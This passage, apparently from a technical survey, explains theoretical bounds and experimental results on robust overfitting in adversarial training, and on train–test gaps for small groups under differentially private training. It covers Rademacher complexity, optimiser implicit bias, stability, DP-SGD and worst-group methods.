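A more general approach bounds the gap for a whole class of functions. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its members can fit random labels. One gives each of the n training examples a random sign, finds the function whose outputs match the signs best, and averages the strength of the match over many draws. If losses lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

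test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · complexity + 3B√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

where "complexity" is that of the losses. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compare this complexity with and without an attack. For linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓ2 norm of at most W (the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares), they prove

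complexity under attack ≤ ordinary complexity + εW√(d/n)

and a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor.

The extra term arises because the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every example's score. When the scores are multiplied by random signs and averaged, this part becomes ε‖w‖₁ times the average of n signs, which is typically about 1/√n in size. If the weights have an ℓ2 norm of W, their ℓ1 norm can be as large as W√d, which happens when they are all equal in size. If the ℓ1 norm is at most W instead, the extra term is only εW/√n, which doesn't depend on d.

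By itself, this explains little of the gap on real images. The ordinary complexity grows with the length of the inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values of 0.5 has a length of about 28. The extra term grows instead with ε√d, which is 0.031 × 55 ≈ 1.7, so it is less than a tenth of the ordinary one. An attack can also weaken the guarantee by bringing training examples closer to the decision boundary.

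*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the analysis to other kinds of attack. If the attack is limited by the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, bounding the ℓ2 norm of the weights is enough to avoid the factor √d. This fits the milder robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found for such attacks, though the strengths of the two kinds of attack are hard to compare.

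For neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the complexity under attack that contains √d, where d is the dimension. A known upper bound without an attack depends on the dimension only logarithmically, but the two results restrict the weights differently, so the comparison is not exact. In Yin and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the robust gap grew with the number of pixels, and penalising the ℓ1 norm reduced it. *Concave Certificates* (2026) found the opposite for convolutional networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The gap was larger with 196 pixels than with 3,136, so input size alone evidently does not predict it well.

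A bound of this kind holds throughout training for any weights within the norm limit. It allows the gap to widen as the weights grow relative to the margins, but it doesn't predict whether or when robust test accuracy will peak.

### When the optimiser keeps the wrong norm small

Bounds for a whole class of models also don't depend on which model training selects. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that gradient descent often selects one with poor robust generalisation. An attack that changes each pixel by up to ε can reduce a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, but gradient descent favours weights with a small ℓ2 norm, which can still have a large ℓ1 norm.

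A classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 and a classifier with a single weight of 1 both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 10 and 1. An attack with ε = 0.05 lowers the first classifier's score by 0.5 and the second's by 0.05.

Spreading the weight is harmless if every feature is equally informative. If each of the 100 features had the value 1 for the positive class, the first classifier's score would be 10, and lowering it by 0.5 would be a 5% drop, the same as for the second classifier. Spreading does harm when it puts weight on features that add little to the score of new inputs, such as noise that happens to match the training labels. This is why spreading can hurt here, even though simplicity bias, which makes a network rely on a single feature, can also make the network easier to attack.

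Tsilivis and colleagues analyse steepest descent, a family of optimisers. Each optimiser measures the length of a step with some norm and takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length. The ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. The ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute entry, gives sign descent.

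Their theorem assumes that some linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack. Steepest descent in the norm ‖·‖ᵣ, with the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, then tends to the largest possible value of

min over i of [y_i (w·x_i) − ε‖w‖₁] / ‖w‖ᵣ

An equivalent problem is to minimise ‖w‖ᵣ + λ‖w‖₁ among weights with y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every example, where λ grows with ε. Adversarial training therefore favours a small ℓ1 norm, but gradient descent also favours a small ℓ2 norm, so the solution is a trade-off between the two. When ε reaches the largest value at which the data are still separable, all these optimisers reach the same solution.

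A small ℓ1 norm isn't always better. Tsilivis and colleagues derive bounds on robust test error for data that a linear classifier with weights w* labels correctly even under attack. "Sparse" means only k of the d entries are non-zero. The table leaves out constants and a common factor of 1/√n.

| Entries of w* | Entries of the inputs | Bound with a small ℓ1 norm | Bound with a small ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
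| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | Sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| Sparse | Sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

The effect of the mismatch is clearest in the last row. Without an attack, the two bounds are similar. With k = 4 and d = 512, the attack adds 4ε to the first bound and about 45ε to the second.

The form of the model can also change which norm stays small. A diagonal linear network replaces each weight w_j by a difference of two squares, u_j² − v_j², and trains u_j and v_j. It can represent the same classifiers as a linear model, but gradient descent favours a small sum of squares of the new parameters. For a given w_j, this sum is smallest when one of the two squares is |w_j| and the other is zero. The total over all weights is then ‖w‖₁, so the same optimiser favours a small ℓ1 norm. The proof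 assumes that the training loss goes to zero, and it guarantees only a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, which might not be the minimum.

In simulations with dense weights and dense inputs, gradient descent, coordinate descent and diagonal networks generalised about equally well without an attack. After adversarial training on few examples, their robust generalisation gaps differed by more than 20 points, and gradient descent on the linear model did worst. This is stronger evidence that the optimiser matters than that the bounds are accurate, because the bounds predict roughly equal performance under attack in the dense case.

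The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 2 and 7 in MNIST, allowing attacks to change each pixel by up to 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent was on average 4.11 percentage points more accurate on attacked test images. Without an attack, the optimiser made little difference. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, however, gradient descent generalised better, and its advantage grew with larger attacks and fewer examples.

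Neither result tests the ℓ1-norm explanation. In a linear model, sign descent, like Adam, keeps the largest weight small, which tends to spread the weights even more than gradient descent does. The linear theory therefore suggests that sign descent should do worse against this attack, but it did so only in the convolutional networks. Tsilivis and colleagues chose sign descent because networks were easier to train with it than with the other alternatives to gradient descent. The experiments show that the optimiser can affect robustness, but nobody can yet say in advance which optimiser suits a given network.

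They also suggest that robust overfitting may occur late because the optimiser's implicit bias takes effect late. In the experiment with two digits, gradient descent led to robust overfitting and sign descent didn't. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, calculate how slowly this bias acts in a linear model under attack. With any constant learning rate, gradient descent approaches its limiting direction at a rate of

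log(log t) / log t

after t steps, and for some data it is no faster. This quantity is 0.28 after a thousand steps and still 0.19 after a million, so it shrinks even more slowly than the 1/log t of ordinary training. Such a slow drift is compatible with changes late in training, but it gives no reason for robust accuracy to start falling soon after a drop in the learning rate. The theorem also doesn't determine whether the limiting direction is more or less robust on new inputs than the directions that training passes through on the way.

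In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) divide training into three stages and prove that a network can converge to a state where it generalises on clean inputs but not on attacked ones.

### Smooth functions and noisy labels

Another line of theory concerns how sharply a model's output changes with its input. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most K·r. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness holds that, for certain data distributions, fitting noisy labels with a small K requires at least about n·d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. This is many more than are needed to fit the labels without limiting K. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n·d is about 150 million.

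More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect this law to the robust generalisation gap, using squared loss. Suppose a function fits the training labels with an average squared error of R, and an attacker can move each input by a distance ρ. The attack changes each output by at most Kρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√R + Kρ)². The robust test loss is at least s², the variance of the label noise, because no function can predict noise. Therefore

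robust gap ≥ s² − (√R + Kρ)²

A smooth function that fits the noise in its training labels must have a gap between its robust performance on training and test data, because it fits well around the training examples but not on new ones. This argument gives a lower bound on the gap, but the bound is largest when the attack size ρ is zero, so it doesn't explain why the gap is larger with an attack than without one. The argument also applies only when the training labels are noisy.

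More and colleagues combine it with an upper bound on the gap, based on Rademacher complexity, to show that a function that fits noise must have a K of at least order n^(1/d), the same order as without an attack. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3,072) ≈ 1.004, so the dependence on n hardly matters unless the images vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions.

The result changes if we consider only functions with a low robust loss on new data. The lower bound on K then depends on ρ. For a function that fits its labels almost perfectly, the bound approaches s/ρ when there is plenty of data. Such a function must be steep enough for an attack to change its output by about as much as the noise does. More and colleagues leave experiments and the cross-entropy loss to future work. Like the original law, their results describe a function that already fits the data, so they don't predict when in training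 the gap appears.

### Stability and the number of steps

Stability analyses take into account the number of training steps. A training method is uniformly stable with constant κ if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on every input by at most κ. The expected generalisation gap is then at most κ.

We can estimate κ by comparing two runs of SGD on training sets that differ in a single example. At most steps, both runs draw the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth, and the learning rate α is small enough, these steps don't move the two sets of parameters further apart. Only steps that draw the differing example can do so, and these occur about once every n steps. After T steps, the expected difference in loss between the two models is therefore at most 2L²αT/n, where L is an upper bound on the length of the gradient.

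Adversarial training breaks this argument because the worst perturbation can change abruptly. In a linear model, the attacker lowers an input coordinate if its weight is slightly positive but raises it if the weight is slightly negative. Two runs with almost the same parameters can therefore train on quite different versions of the same image. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the bound for convex losses becomes

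gap ≤ (2L·M·ε + 2L²/n) · αT

where M measures how quickly the gradient changes with the input. The term with ε grows at every step and doesn't shrink with more data. For some losses, the two runs do move apart by at least an amount proportional to ε√T. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, prove a similar bound for several machines that train together.

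This analysis predicts a best time to stop. Training loss falls with more steps while the bound on the gap rises, so their sum first falls and then rises, much like robust test error. Minimising the sum gives

T* = D / (α√(2L·M·ε + 2L²/n))

where D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. A stronger attack should bring the best moment forward. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of ε with a fixed learning rate, and robust test accuracy fell faster as ε rose from 2/255 to 10/255. But Wei and colleagues found a smaller decline at 12/255 and 16/255 than at 8/255, so the pattern doesn't seem to continue for larger attacks.

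The usual learning-rate schedule is a more serious problem for this explanation. When the learning rate varies, αT becomes the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With the usual two tenfold drops, about 95% of this sum comes from the passes before the first drop, but robust accuracy falls mostly after it. The bound can still be correct, since it is only an upper limit, but it doesn't explain why robust accuracy falls when it does.

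The term that doesn't shrink with more data may also overstate the gap. For linear models with a limit on the weights, Yin and colleagues' bound goes to zero as the training set grows, regardless of the optimiser. Two runs can also end with different parameters and still have almost the same loss on new data.

In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues designed a method to remove the extra term. It adds a penalty (p/2)‖w − u‖² to the adversarial loss, where u is a running average of earlier parameters. The guarantee requires p to be large enough to outweigh any downward curvature of the loss, and they acknowledge that their assumptions don't fully describe deep networks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Another model labelled the extra images.

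| Loss | SGD | New method | SGD, extra images | New method, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial loss | 50.80% | 51.66% | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% | 59.45% | 62.76% |

The new method adds less than one point with the ordinary adversarial loss and about three with TRADES, while extra images add about 7.5 points in every case. Combining the two adds almost exactly the sum of their separate gains, as expected if instability and too little data contribute separately to the gap. On these figures, the shortage of data matters more. The evidence that the new method's gain comes from stability is weaker, because averaging the parameters during training gives comparable robust accuracy without the same guarantee.

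## Can training guarantee that test behaviour matches training behaviour?

Uniform stability, used in the last section, limits how much one training example can change a model's loss. Kulynych and colleagues rely on a stronger kind of stability, which limits how much one example can change the trained model itself. It therefore limits the change in all of the model's behaviour, including its accuracy in a subgroup and under attack. Training methods designed to protect privacy provide this stronger stability.

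### Why stability is enough

Write T(S) for the parameters that a randomised training procedure T produces from a training set S. The procedure is total-variation stable with constant s if, for any two training sets S and S′ of the same size that differ in one example, and for any set K of parameter settings,

P[T(S) ∈ K] ≤ P[T(S′) ∈ K] + s

In other words, the total variation distance between the distributions of T(S) and T(S′) is at most s.

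A useful procedure can't have a small s without randomness. If T is deterministic and changing one example alters even the tenth decimal place of one parameter, the two distributions don't overlap and s is 1. Random starting weights may not help much, since the two sets of possible models still aren't guaranteed to overlap.

Kulynych and colleagues prove that a procedure with stability constant s satisfies distributional generalisation with the same constant. For every function φ(z; θ) with values between 0 and 1, the average on training examples and the average on fresh examples then differ by at most s. The proof replaces one training example with an independent copy. Draw a random training set S, pick a random example z from it, and draw a fresh example z′ from the same distribution. Let S′ be S with z′ in place of z. The two sets differ in one example, so stability gives

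E[φ(z; T(S))] ≤ E[φ(z; T(S′))] + s

The left side is the average of φ on training examples, because z belongs to the training set. The right side is the average on fresh examples, because S′ is an ordinary random training set and z is independent of it. The training average therefore exceeds the test average by at most s. Swapping S and S′ in the inequality gives the same limit in the other direction, which completes the proof.

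The argument depends only on the range of φ, so computing φ may even involve a full adversarial attack on the model. Differential privacy also holds after any further processing of the model, a property that *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) calls closure under postprocessing.

### From privacy to stability

A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all S and S′ that differ in one example and every set K,

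P[T(S) ∈ K] ≤ e^ε · P[T(S′) ∈ K] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's data can increase the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.105, so little can be learned from the model about whether that person was in the training set. Total-variation stability is the special case with ε = 0.

To turn a privacy guarantee into a stability constant, take the set K for which the two probabilities differ most. Let a = P[T(S) ∈ K] and b = P[T(S′) ∈ K], so that s = a − b. Privacy applies to K, and also to its complement with S and S′ exchanged:

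a ≤ e^ε · b + δ  and  1 − b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a) + δ

Adding the two gives 1 + s ≤ e^ε(1 − s) + 2δ, and therefore

s ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

Kulynych and colleagues derive this limit in terms of the errors of a statistical test, and show that no smaller limit holds for every private algorithm. For example, when δ = 0, an algorithm reaches the limit if it receives one yes-or-no answer, reports it correctly with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise reports the opposite. Changing the answer changes the probability that the algorithm reports "yes" by exactly (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

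An older and looser limit is e^ε − 1 + δ. The table compares the two for δ = 0.

| ε | Older limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.999 |

The older limit is useless once ε passes 0.69, because it then exceeds 1, the largest possible gap. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still uses this limit, but warns that privacy strong enough to make it informative may be impractical. The tight limit is better but still guarantees little at the values of ε used in practice. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) gives the typical range as 1 to 10. At ε = 8, the tight limit allows a gap of 99.9 percentage points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most five points requires ε to be about 0.1.

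### A separate guarantee for small groups

Distributional generalisation alone bounds the gap within a group by s/q, where q is the group's share of the data. Stability gives a better bound because it limits the influence of every example, including those of a rare kind.

The same proof works within the group if we consider only training sets with at least one member of the group. We pick z from the members in the training set and replace it with a fresh member z′. The new training set has as many members as the old one, so it is just as typical of the sets we are considering. The expected gap within the group is therefore at most s, with no division by q. Kulynych and colleagues also include training sets without the group in the test average. Their proof is loose on this point, but this only matters for groups so rare that a training set might miss them.

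For blond men in CelebA, s = 0.05 therefore guarantees an expected gap of at most 5 points. Kulynych and colleagues also prove the strong version of distributional generalisation for the data as a whole. This version averages absolute gaps, and the average is at most 4s if there are at least 2/s² training examples. With s = 0.05, the limit is 20 points and requires at least 800 examples.

### Clipping, noise and sampling

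The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which changes each step of SGD as follows:

1. Include each training example in the batch independently with probability p̄.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of each example separately, and shorten it to length C if it is longer: g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
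4. Divide by the batch size and take an ordinary SGD step.

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. Berrada and colleagues estimate that ε is roughly proportional to B√T/(σN), where B is the batch size, T the number of steps, σ the noise scale and N the number of training examples. Halving ε therefore takes about twice the noise or a quarter of the steps.

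DP-SGD does nothing to help a rare group. Kulynych and colleagues therefore combine it with importance sampling, in a method they call DP-IS-SGD. If there are m groups and group g has share q_g of the data, each of its members enters the batch with probability

p̄/(m · q_g)

On average, a batch then contains N · q_g · p̄/(m · q_g) = N · p̄/m examples from each group, so all groups are equally represented and the batch size stays the same. In CelebA, the method samples each blond man with probability 29p̄ and each non-blond woman with probability 0.57p̄.

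Multiplying the loss of rare examples would be simpler, but clipping can cancel the effect. If an example's gradient is already longer than C, clipping shortens it to C however much the loss is multiplied. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) identify this conflict and measure its effect in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*.

Sampling some examples more often than others also weakens the privacy guarantee. A person whose photograph enters more batches has less privacy, and the guarantee has to hold for everyone. DP-IS-SGD therefore has only the guarantee that DP-SGD would have if it sampled every example with the highest probability that DP-IS-SGD uses for any example. That probability is higher when the smallest group is smaller, so the guarantee is weaker for a given amount of noise.

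### What happened on CelebA

Kulynych and colleagues define disparity as the largest difference in performance between any two groups. On CelebA, with ε between 2 and 12, DP-IS-SGD reduced the disparity in accuracy by 40 to 60 points compared with DP-SGD. Average test accuracy fell by about 8 points.

Accuracies by group show why both parts of the method are necessary. These networks trained for all 50 passes, with no other regularisation.

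| Method | Blond men, training | Blond men, test | Other women, training | Other women, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 99% | 42% | 100% | 97% |
| SGD with importance sampling | 100% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| DP-SGD | 41% | 29% | 96% | 98% |
| DP-IS-SGD | 96% | 85% | 88% | 91% |

"Other women" are women who aren't blond, and they are the largest group. Importance sampling alone didn't help, much as importance weighting fails when a network interpolates. DP-SGD alone reduced the gap for blond men from 57 points to 12, but mostly because the network no longer fitted them in training. With both methods, the network fitted blond men in training and kept most of that accuracy on new photographs.

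The last row also shows that the train–test gap in worst-group accuracy, the measure Kulynych and colleagues use, can understate how much accuracy drops for a single group. The worst group is non-blond women in training (88%) and blond men at test (85%), so the measured gap is 3 points, but accuracy for blond men drops by 11 points.

Results on other data were less favourable. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, DP-IS-SGD reduced disparity but greatly lowered average accuracy. The smallest of the dataset's 13 groups has 309 of about 550,000 training images, so the highest sampling probability is very large. On census data with ε of about 0.7, disparity fell from 85 points with DP-SGD to 25 with DP-IS-SGD, but average accuracy also fell, from 80.2% to 76.6%.

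### Why measured gaps are smaller than the limit

For ε between 2 and 12, the theorem allows gaps of 76 to almost 100 points. If the private networks in the table had a similar ε, the theorem alone doesn't explain why their gaps were as small as 11 and 12 points.

The bounds that follow from ε alone are loose partly because the pair (ε, δ) is a crude summary of what DP-SGD does. Kulynych and colleagues calculate ε using Gaussian differential privacy, which describes an algorithm by a single number μ. Telling apart the algorithm's outputs on S and S′ must be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. The total variation distance between these curves gives a stability constant of 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With δ = 10⁻⁵, ε values of 1, 2 and 8 correspond to μ values of about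 0.27, 0.50 and 1.67. The stability constants are then 0.11, 0.20 and 0.60, well below the 0.46, 0.76 and 0.999 that follow from ε alone.

These figures may be too optimistic, because the stability proof and the privacy analysis of DP-IS-SGD define neighbouring datasets differently. Neighbouring datasets differ by replacing an example in the proof, but by adding one in the privacy analysis. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, which can double ε or μ. With μ doubled, the three constants become 0.21, 0.38 and 0.90.

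Most examples also have more privacy than the worst case. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculated a separate ε for each training example from the actual length of its gradients. On MNIST the median was only 0.43, which would give a limit of about 0.21. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) also found stronger privacy for many examples, especially towards the end of training.

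But individual accounting explains least well how a model behaves on the groups where it does badly. On CIFAR-10, the individual ε values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, with a median of 6.7, for which the limit is still 0.998. Examples with a high training loss had the weakest privacy. The average ε for cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, was 44% higher than for cars, the class with the highest.

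The theorem also covers every possible φ, including the best available test of whether an example was in the training set. Accuracy on blond men is one such function, and its gap between training and test can be far below the maximum. So far, small gaps at a large ε are an experimental finding that is consistent with the theory but not predicted by it.

### Noise without a guarantee

When privacy isn't needed, clipping and heavy noise may reduce accuracy for no benefit. Kulynych and colleagues therefore also tried adding Gaussian noise to the gradients without clipping them. This removes the guarantee, because an unclipped gradient can be large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

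One study compared noise with an ℓ2 penalty in three methods for improving worst-group accuracy. All versions also used the validation set to choose when to stop training. The table gives worst-group test accuracies. UTKFace is a collection of face photographs.

| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | iNaturalist | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, ℓ2 | 82.4% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 70.4% |
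| Importance sampling, noise | 84.9% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Importance weighting, ℓ2 | 89.0% | 86.5% | 67.6% | 65.7% | 68.1% |
| Importance weighting, noise | 88.5% | 88.5% | 70.9% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| Group DRO, ℓ2 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 75.9% |
| Group DRO, noise | 83.3% | 87.5% | 56.4% | 71.3% | 78.0% |

Noise did better than an ℓ2 penalty in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all three on CivilComments. Most differences are small, however, and noise lowered accuracy by 11 points with group DRO on iNaturalist. Kulynych and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the exact ranking of the methods. Validation and test accuracy differed by up to five points in their experiments, and they repeated only the CelebA runs on different splits of the data. Noise is therefore a reasonable alternative to an ℓ2 penalty, but the table doesn't show that it is generally better.

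In adversarial training, the effect on the gap was clearer. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 had a gap of about 30 points between its robust accuracy in training and at test. Every level of gradient noise that Kulynych and colleagues tried reduced this gap to under 10 points. With a small amount of noise (σ = 0.0005), robust test accuracy was higher than without noise and about the same as with early stopping. With more noise, robust test accuracy fell, so a smaller gap didn't always mean a more robust network.

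### Harm to small groups

A guarantee about the gap does not ensure that the behaviour is good. A procedure that always returns the same classifier has s = 0, even if that classifier never predicts "blond".

Private training can make a model less accurate on small groups, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They reduced the number of eights in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500. A network trained without privacy classified 97% of eights and 99% of twos correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy was 77% on eights and 98% on twos.

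Neither clipping nor noise, the two parts of DP-SGD, does this much damage alone. With only one of them, accuracy on eights was 93%. The combination is probably worse because clipping removes far more of the signal from eights than from common digits, and noise then obscures much of what is left. Late in training with both, the average gradient had a length of about 110 for eights and 11 for common digits, while the clipping limit was 1. A random batch of 256 also contains only two or three eights. Training for longer didn't close the gap between the classes, and with only 50 eights the private network couldn't learn the class at all.

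The definition of differential privacy makes this harm unavoidable only for very small groups, because a model that may not depend on any one person can't learn much from a few. The restriction weakens quickly with group size, since changing k examples can change probabilities by a factor of up to e^(kε). For 500 examples and ε = 1, that factor is e^500, which is no restriction in practice. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) concludes that such bounds can't explain the harm seen in experiments. Its remedy adjusts the clipping limit during training but never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing class.

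Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse the algorithm itself in a small image network. In their upper bound on a group's test loss, the term due to privacy noise is proportional to

1/(clipping factor × group's share of the data × feature-to-noise ratio)

The clipping factor is smaller for groups with long gradients, and the feature-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the group's features with the privacy noise. A group can therefore lose accuracy because it is rare, its gradients are long or its features are weak. This may explain why the smallest group doesn't always lose the most. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that accuracy fell 68 points for a rare digit and 7 points for the common ones, but that minorities did not consistently lose more than other groups on two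 census datasets.

Xu and Chen also argue that privacy noise makes networks easier to attack, because the noise enters the weights, where an attacker can exploit it. Their private CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 3, had 58% accuracy on clean test images and 3% under attack. The low accuracy under attack may not be due to the noise, since they give no figure for the same network without privacy, and ordinary training also leaves robust accuracy near zero on CIFAR-10. Private training on clean images can at best guarantee that robustness is about equally poor on training and test images, so a developer who wants a robust model still has to train for robustness.

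### Can better methods avoid the harm?

Berrada and colleagues argue that the harm isn't inherent in private training. They fine-tuned large pretrained networks on chest X-rays with ε = 8. On one dataset, AUC was 89.24% with privacy and 89.97% without. On another, the differences in AUC between groups defined by age, sex and race weren't systematically larger with privacy. They caution that this result may require groups of some minimum size.

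Equal AUC doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, and careful tuning may not be enough. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) examined several performance measures and couldn't confirm an earlier claim that the disparity mainly comes from reusing settings chosen for non-private training. Pretraining isn't a sure remedy either. Xu and Chen pretrained a ResNet-18 on upright CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Test accuracy fell from 91% without rotation to 37% with a rotation of 67.5°. Berrada and colleagues, however, got good results on X-rays after pretraining on ordinary photographs, so it is hard to say in advance how similar the pretraining and fine-tuning data must be.

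ASC, a method from Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, tries more directly to help the worst group. Like group DRO, it gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and it uses these weights to decide how many examples to draw from each group. It also lowers the clipping limit for groups it samples more heavily, so that every group has the same privacy guarantee. This avoids the problem in DP-IS-SGD, where the most heavily sampled group determines the guarantee for everyone. The table gives worst-group test accuracies at ε = 1. The CelebA task here is to predict sex, and the MNIST data contain few eights.

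| Method | MNIST with few eights | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| DP-SGD with weighted loss | 62.8% | 28.3% | 44.9% |
| ASC | 75.2% | 64.4% | 46.3% |

On CelebA, weighting the loss recovers much less than ASC, as expected if clipping undoes the weights. ASC had the highest average accuracy over groups on all three datasets, so the improvement didn't come at the expense of other groups. However, 64.4% is still low for telling men from women in portraits, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues didn't test DP-IS-SGD. At ε = 0.1, where the theorem would guarantee a gap of at most five points, all the methods they tested performed poorly. No method here combines an informative guarantee with good accuracy on a small group.

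### An unchanged distribution

The proof also requires z and z′ to come from the same distribution. If deployment data come from a different distribution than the training data, exchanging the two examples changes the averages, and stability no longer limits the gap.

The guarantee for groups still holds if only the proportions of the groups change, so the expected gap within each group is at most s. A developer can then estimate the expected test accuracy to within s by averaging the groups' training accuracies, weighted by the new proportions. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the photographs within a group, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner, or groups missing from the training data.

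## What narrows the gaps in practice, and at what cost?

A group's test accuracy is its training accuracy minus its generalisation gap, so a remedy can raise training accuracy, narrow the gap, or do both. A strong ℓ2 penalty or heavy gradient noise can narrow the gap without improving test accuracy, whereas regularised group DRO narrowed it in CelebA's worst group while keeping training accuracy high. Most comparisons of remedies report only test accuracy, so we often can't tell whether a remedy changed training accuracy, the gap, or both.

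### Twenty methods for subgroups

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 randomly chosen settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. The main comparison used no group labels, either for training or for choosing settings. Methods that need groups, such as group DRO, treated the classes as groups.

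To describe how groups can go wrong, they split each input into core features c and attributes a, such as the background. By Bayes' theorem,

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y)/P(c)] · [P(a | y, c)/P(a | c)] · P(y)

The factor P(c | y)/P(c) should be the same wherever people use the model. Spurious correlations and rare attributes both distort the factor that contains the attribute a, and unequal class sizes distort P(y). Some attributes may also not appear in the training data at all.

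Existing methods improved worst-group accuracy when the main problem was a spurious correlation or unequal class sizes. They did little for rare attributes and gave no consistent gain for missing ones. Averaged over all 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% with ERM, 64.5% with group DRO and 66.2% with deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer. Gains varied widely between datasets. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with unequal class sizes, deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray dataset, where the main problem is rare attributes, no method beat ERM by more than 0.1 points.

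Yang and colleagues then balanced the data either while the network learned its features or while it trained its last layer. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Main problem | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Unequal classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attributes | +1.1 | 0.0 |
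| Missing attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This fits the earlier finding that networks usually learn the core feature but give it too little weight. Balancing only the last layer also discards less data than subsampling, because the other layers can still learn from every example. Better features may need better pretraining. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently when they started from networks pretrained on larger, more varied image collections.

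Some of the gain on unequal classes may come simply from predicting the rare label more often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease, and a network recognises 50 of them and raises 18 false alarms. If a lower threshold makes it recognise 80 and raise 108 false alarms, accuracy on the ill patients rises from 50% to 80%, but precision, the share of positive diagnoses that are right, falls from 74% to 43%. Among the models Yang and colleagues tested, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Changing the threshold affects predictions on training and test data alike, so it can raise worst-group accuracy without making the model generalise any better.

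### Why validation labels matter so much

The developer has to choose the learning rate, the penalty and the stopping time, all of which affect accuracy on the worst group. Training accuracy and average validation accuracy are poor guides, because both can be high even when the model fails on a rare group. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing when to stop with an ideal choice that maximises worst-group accuracy. Compared with that ideal, stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 15.0 points, and by 30.9 points on CheXpert.

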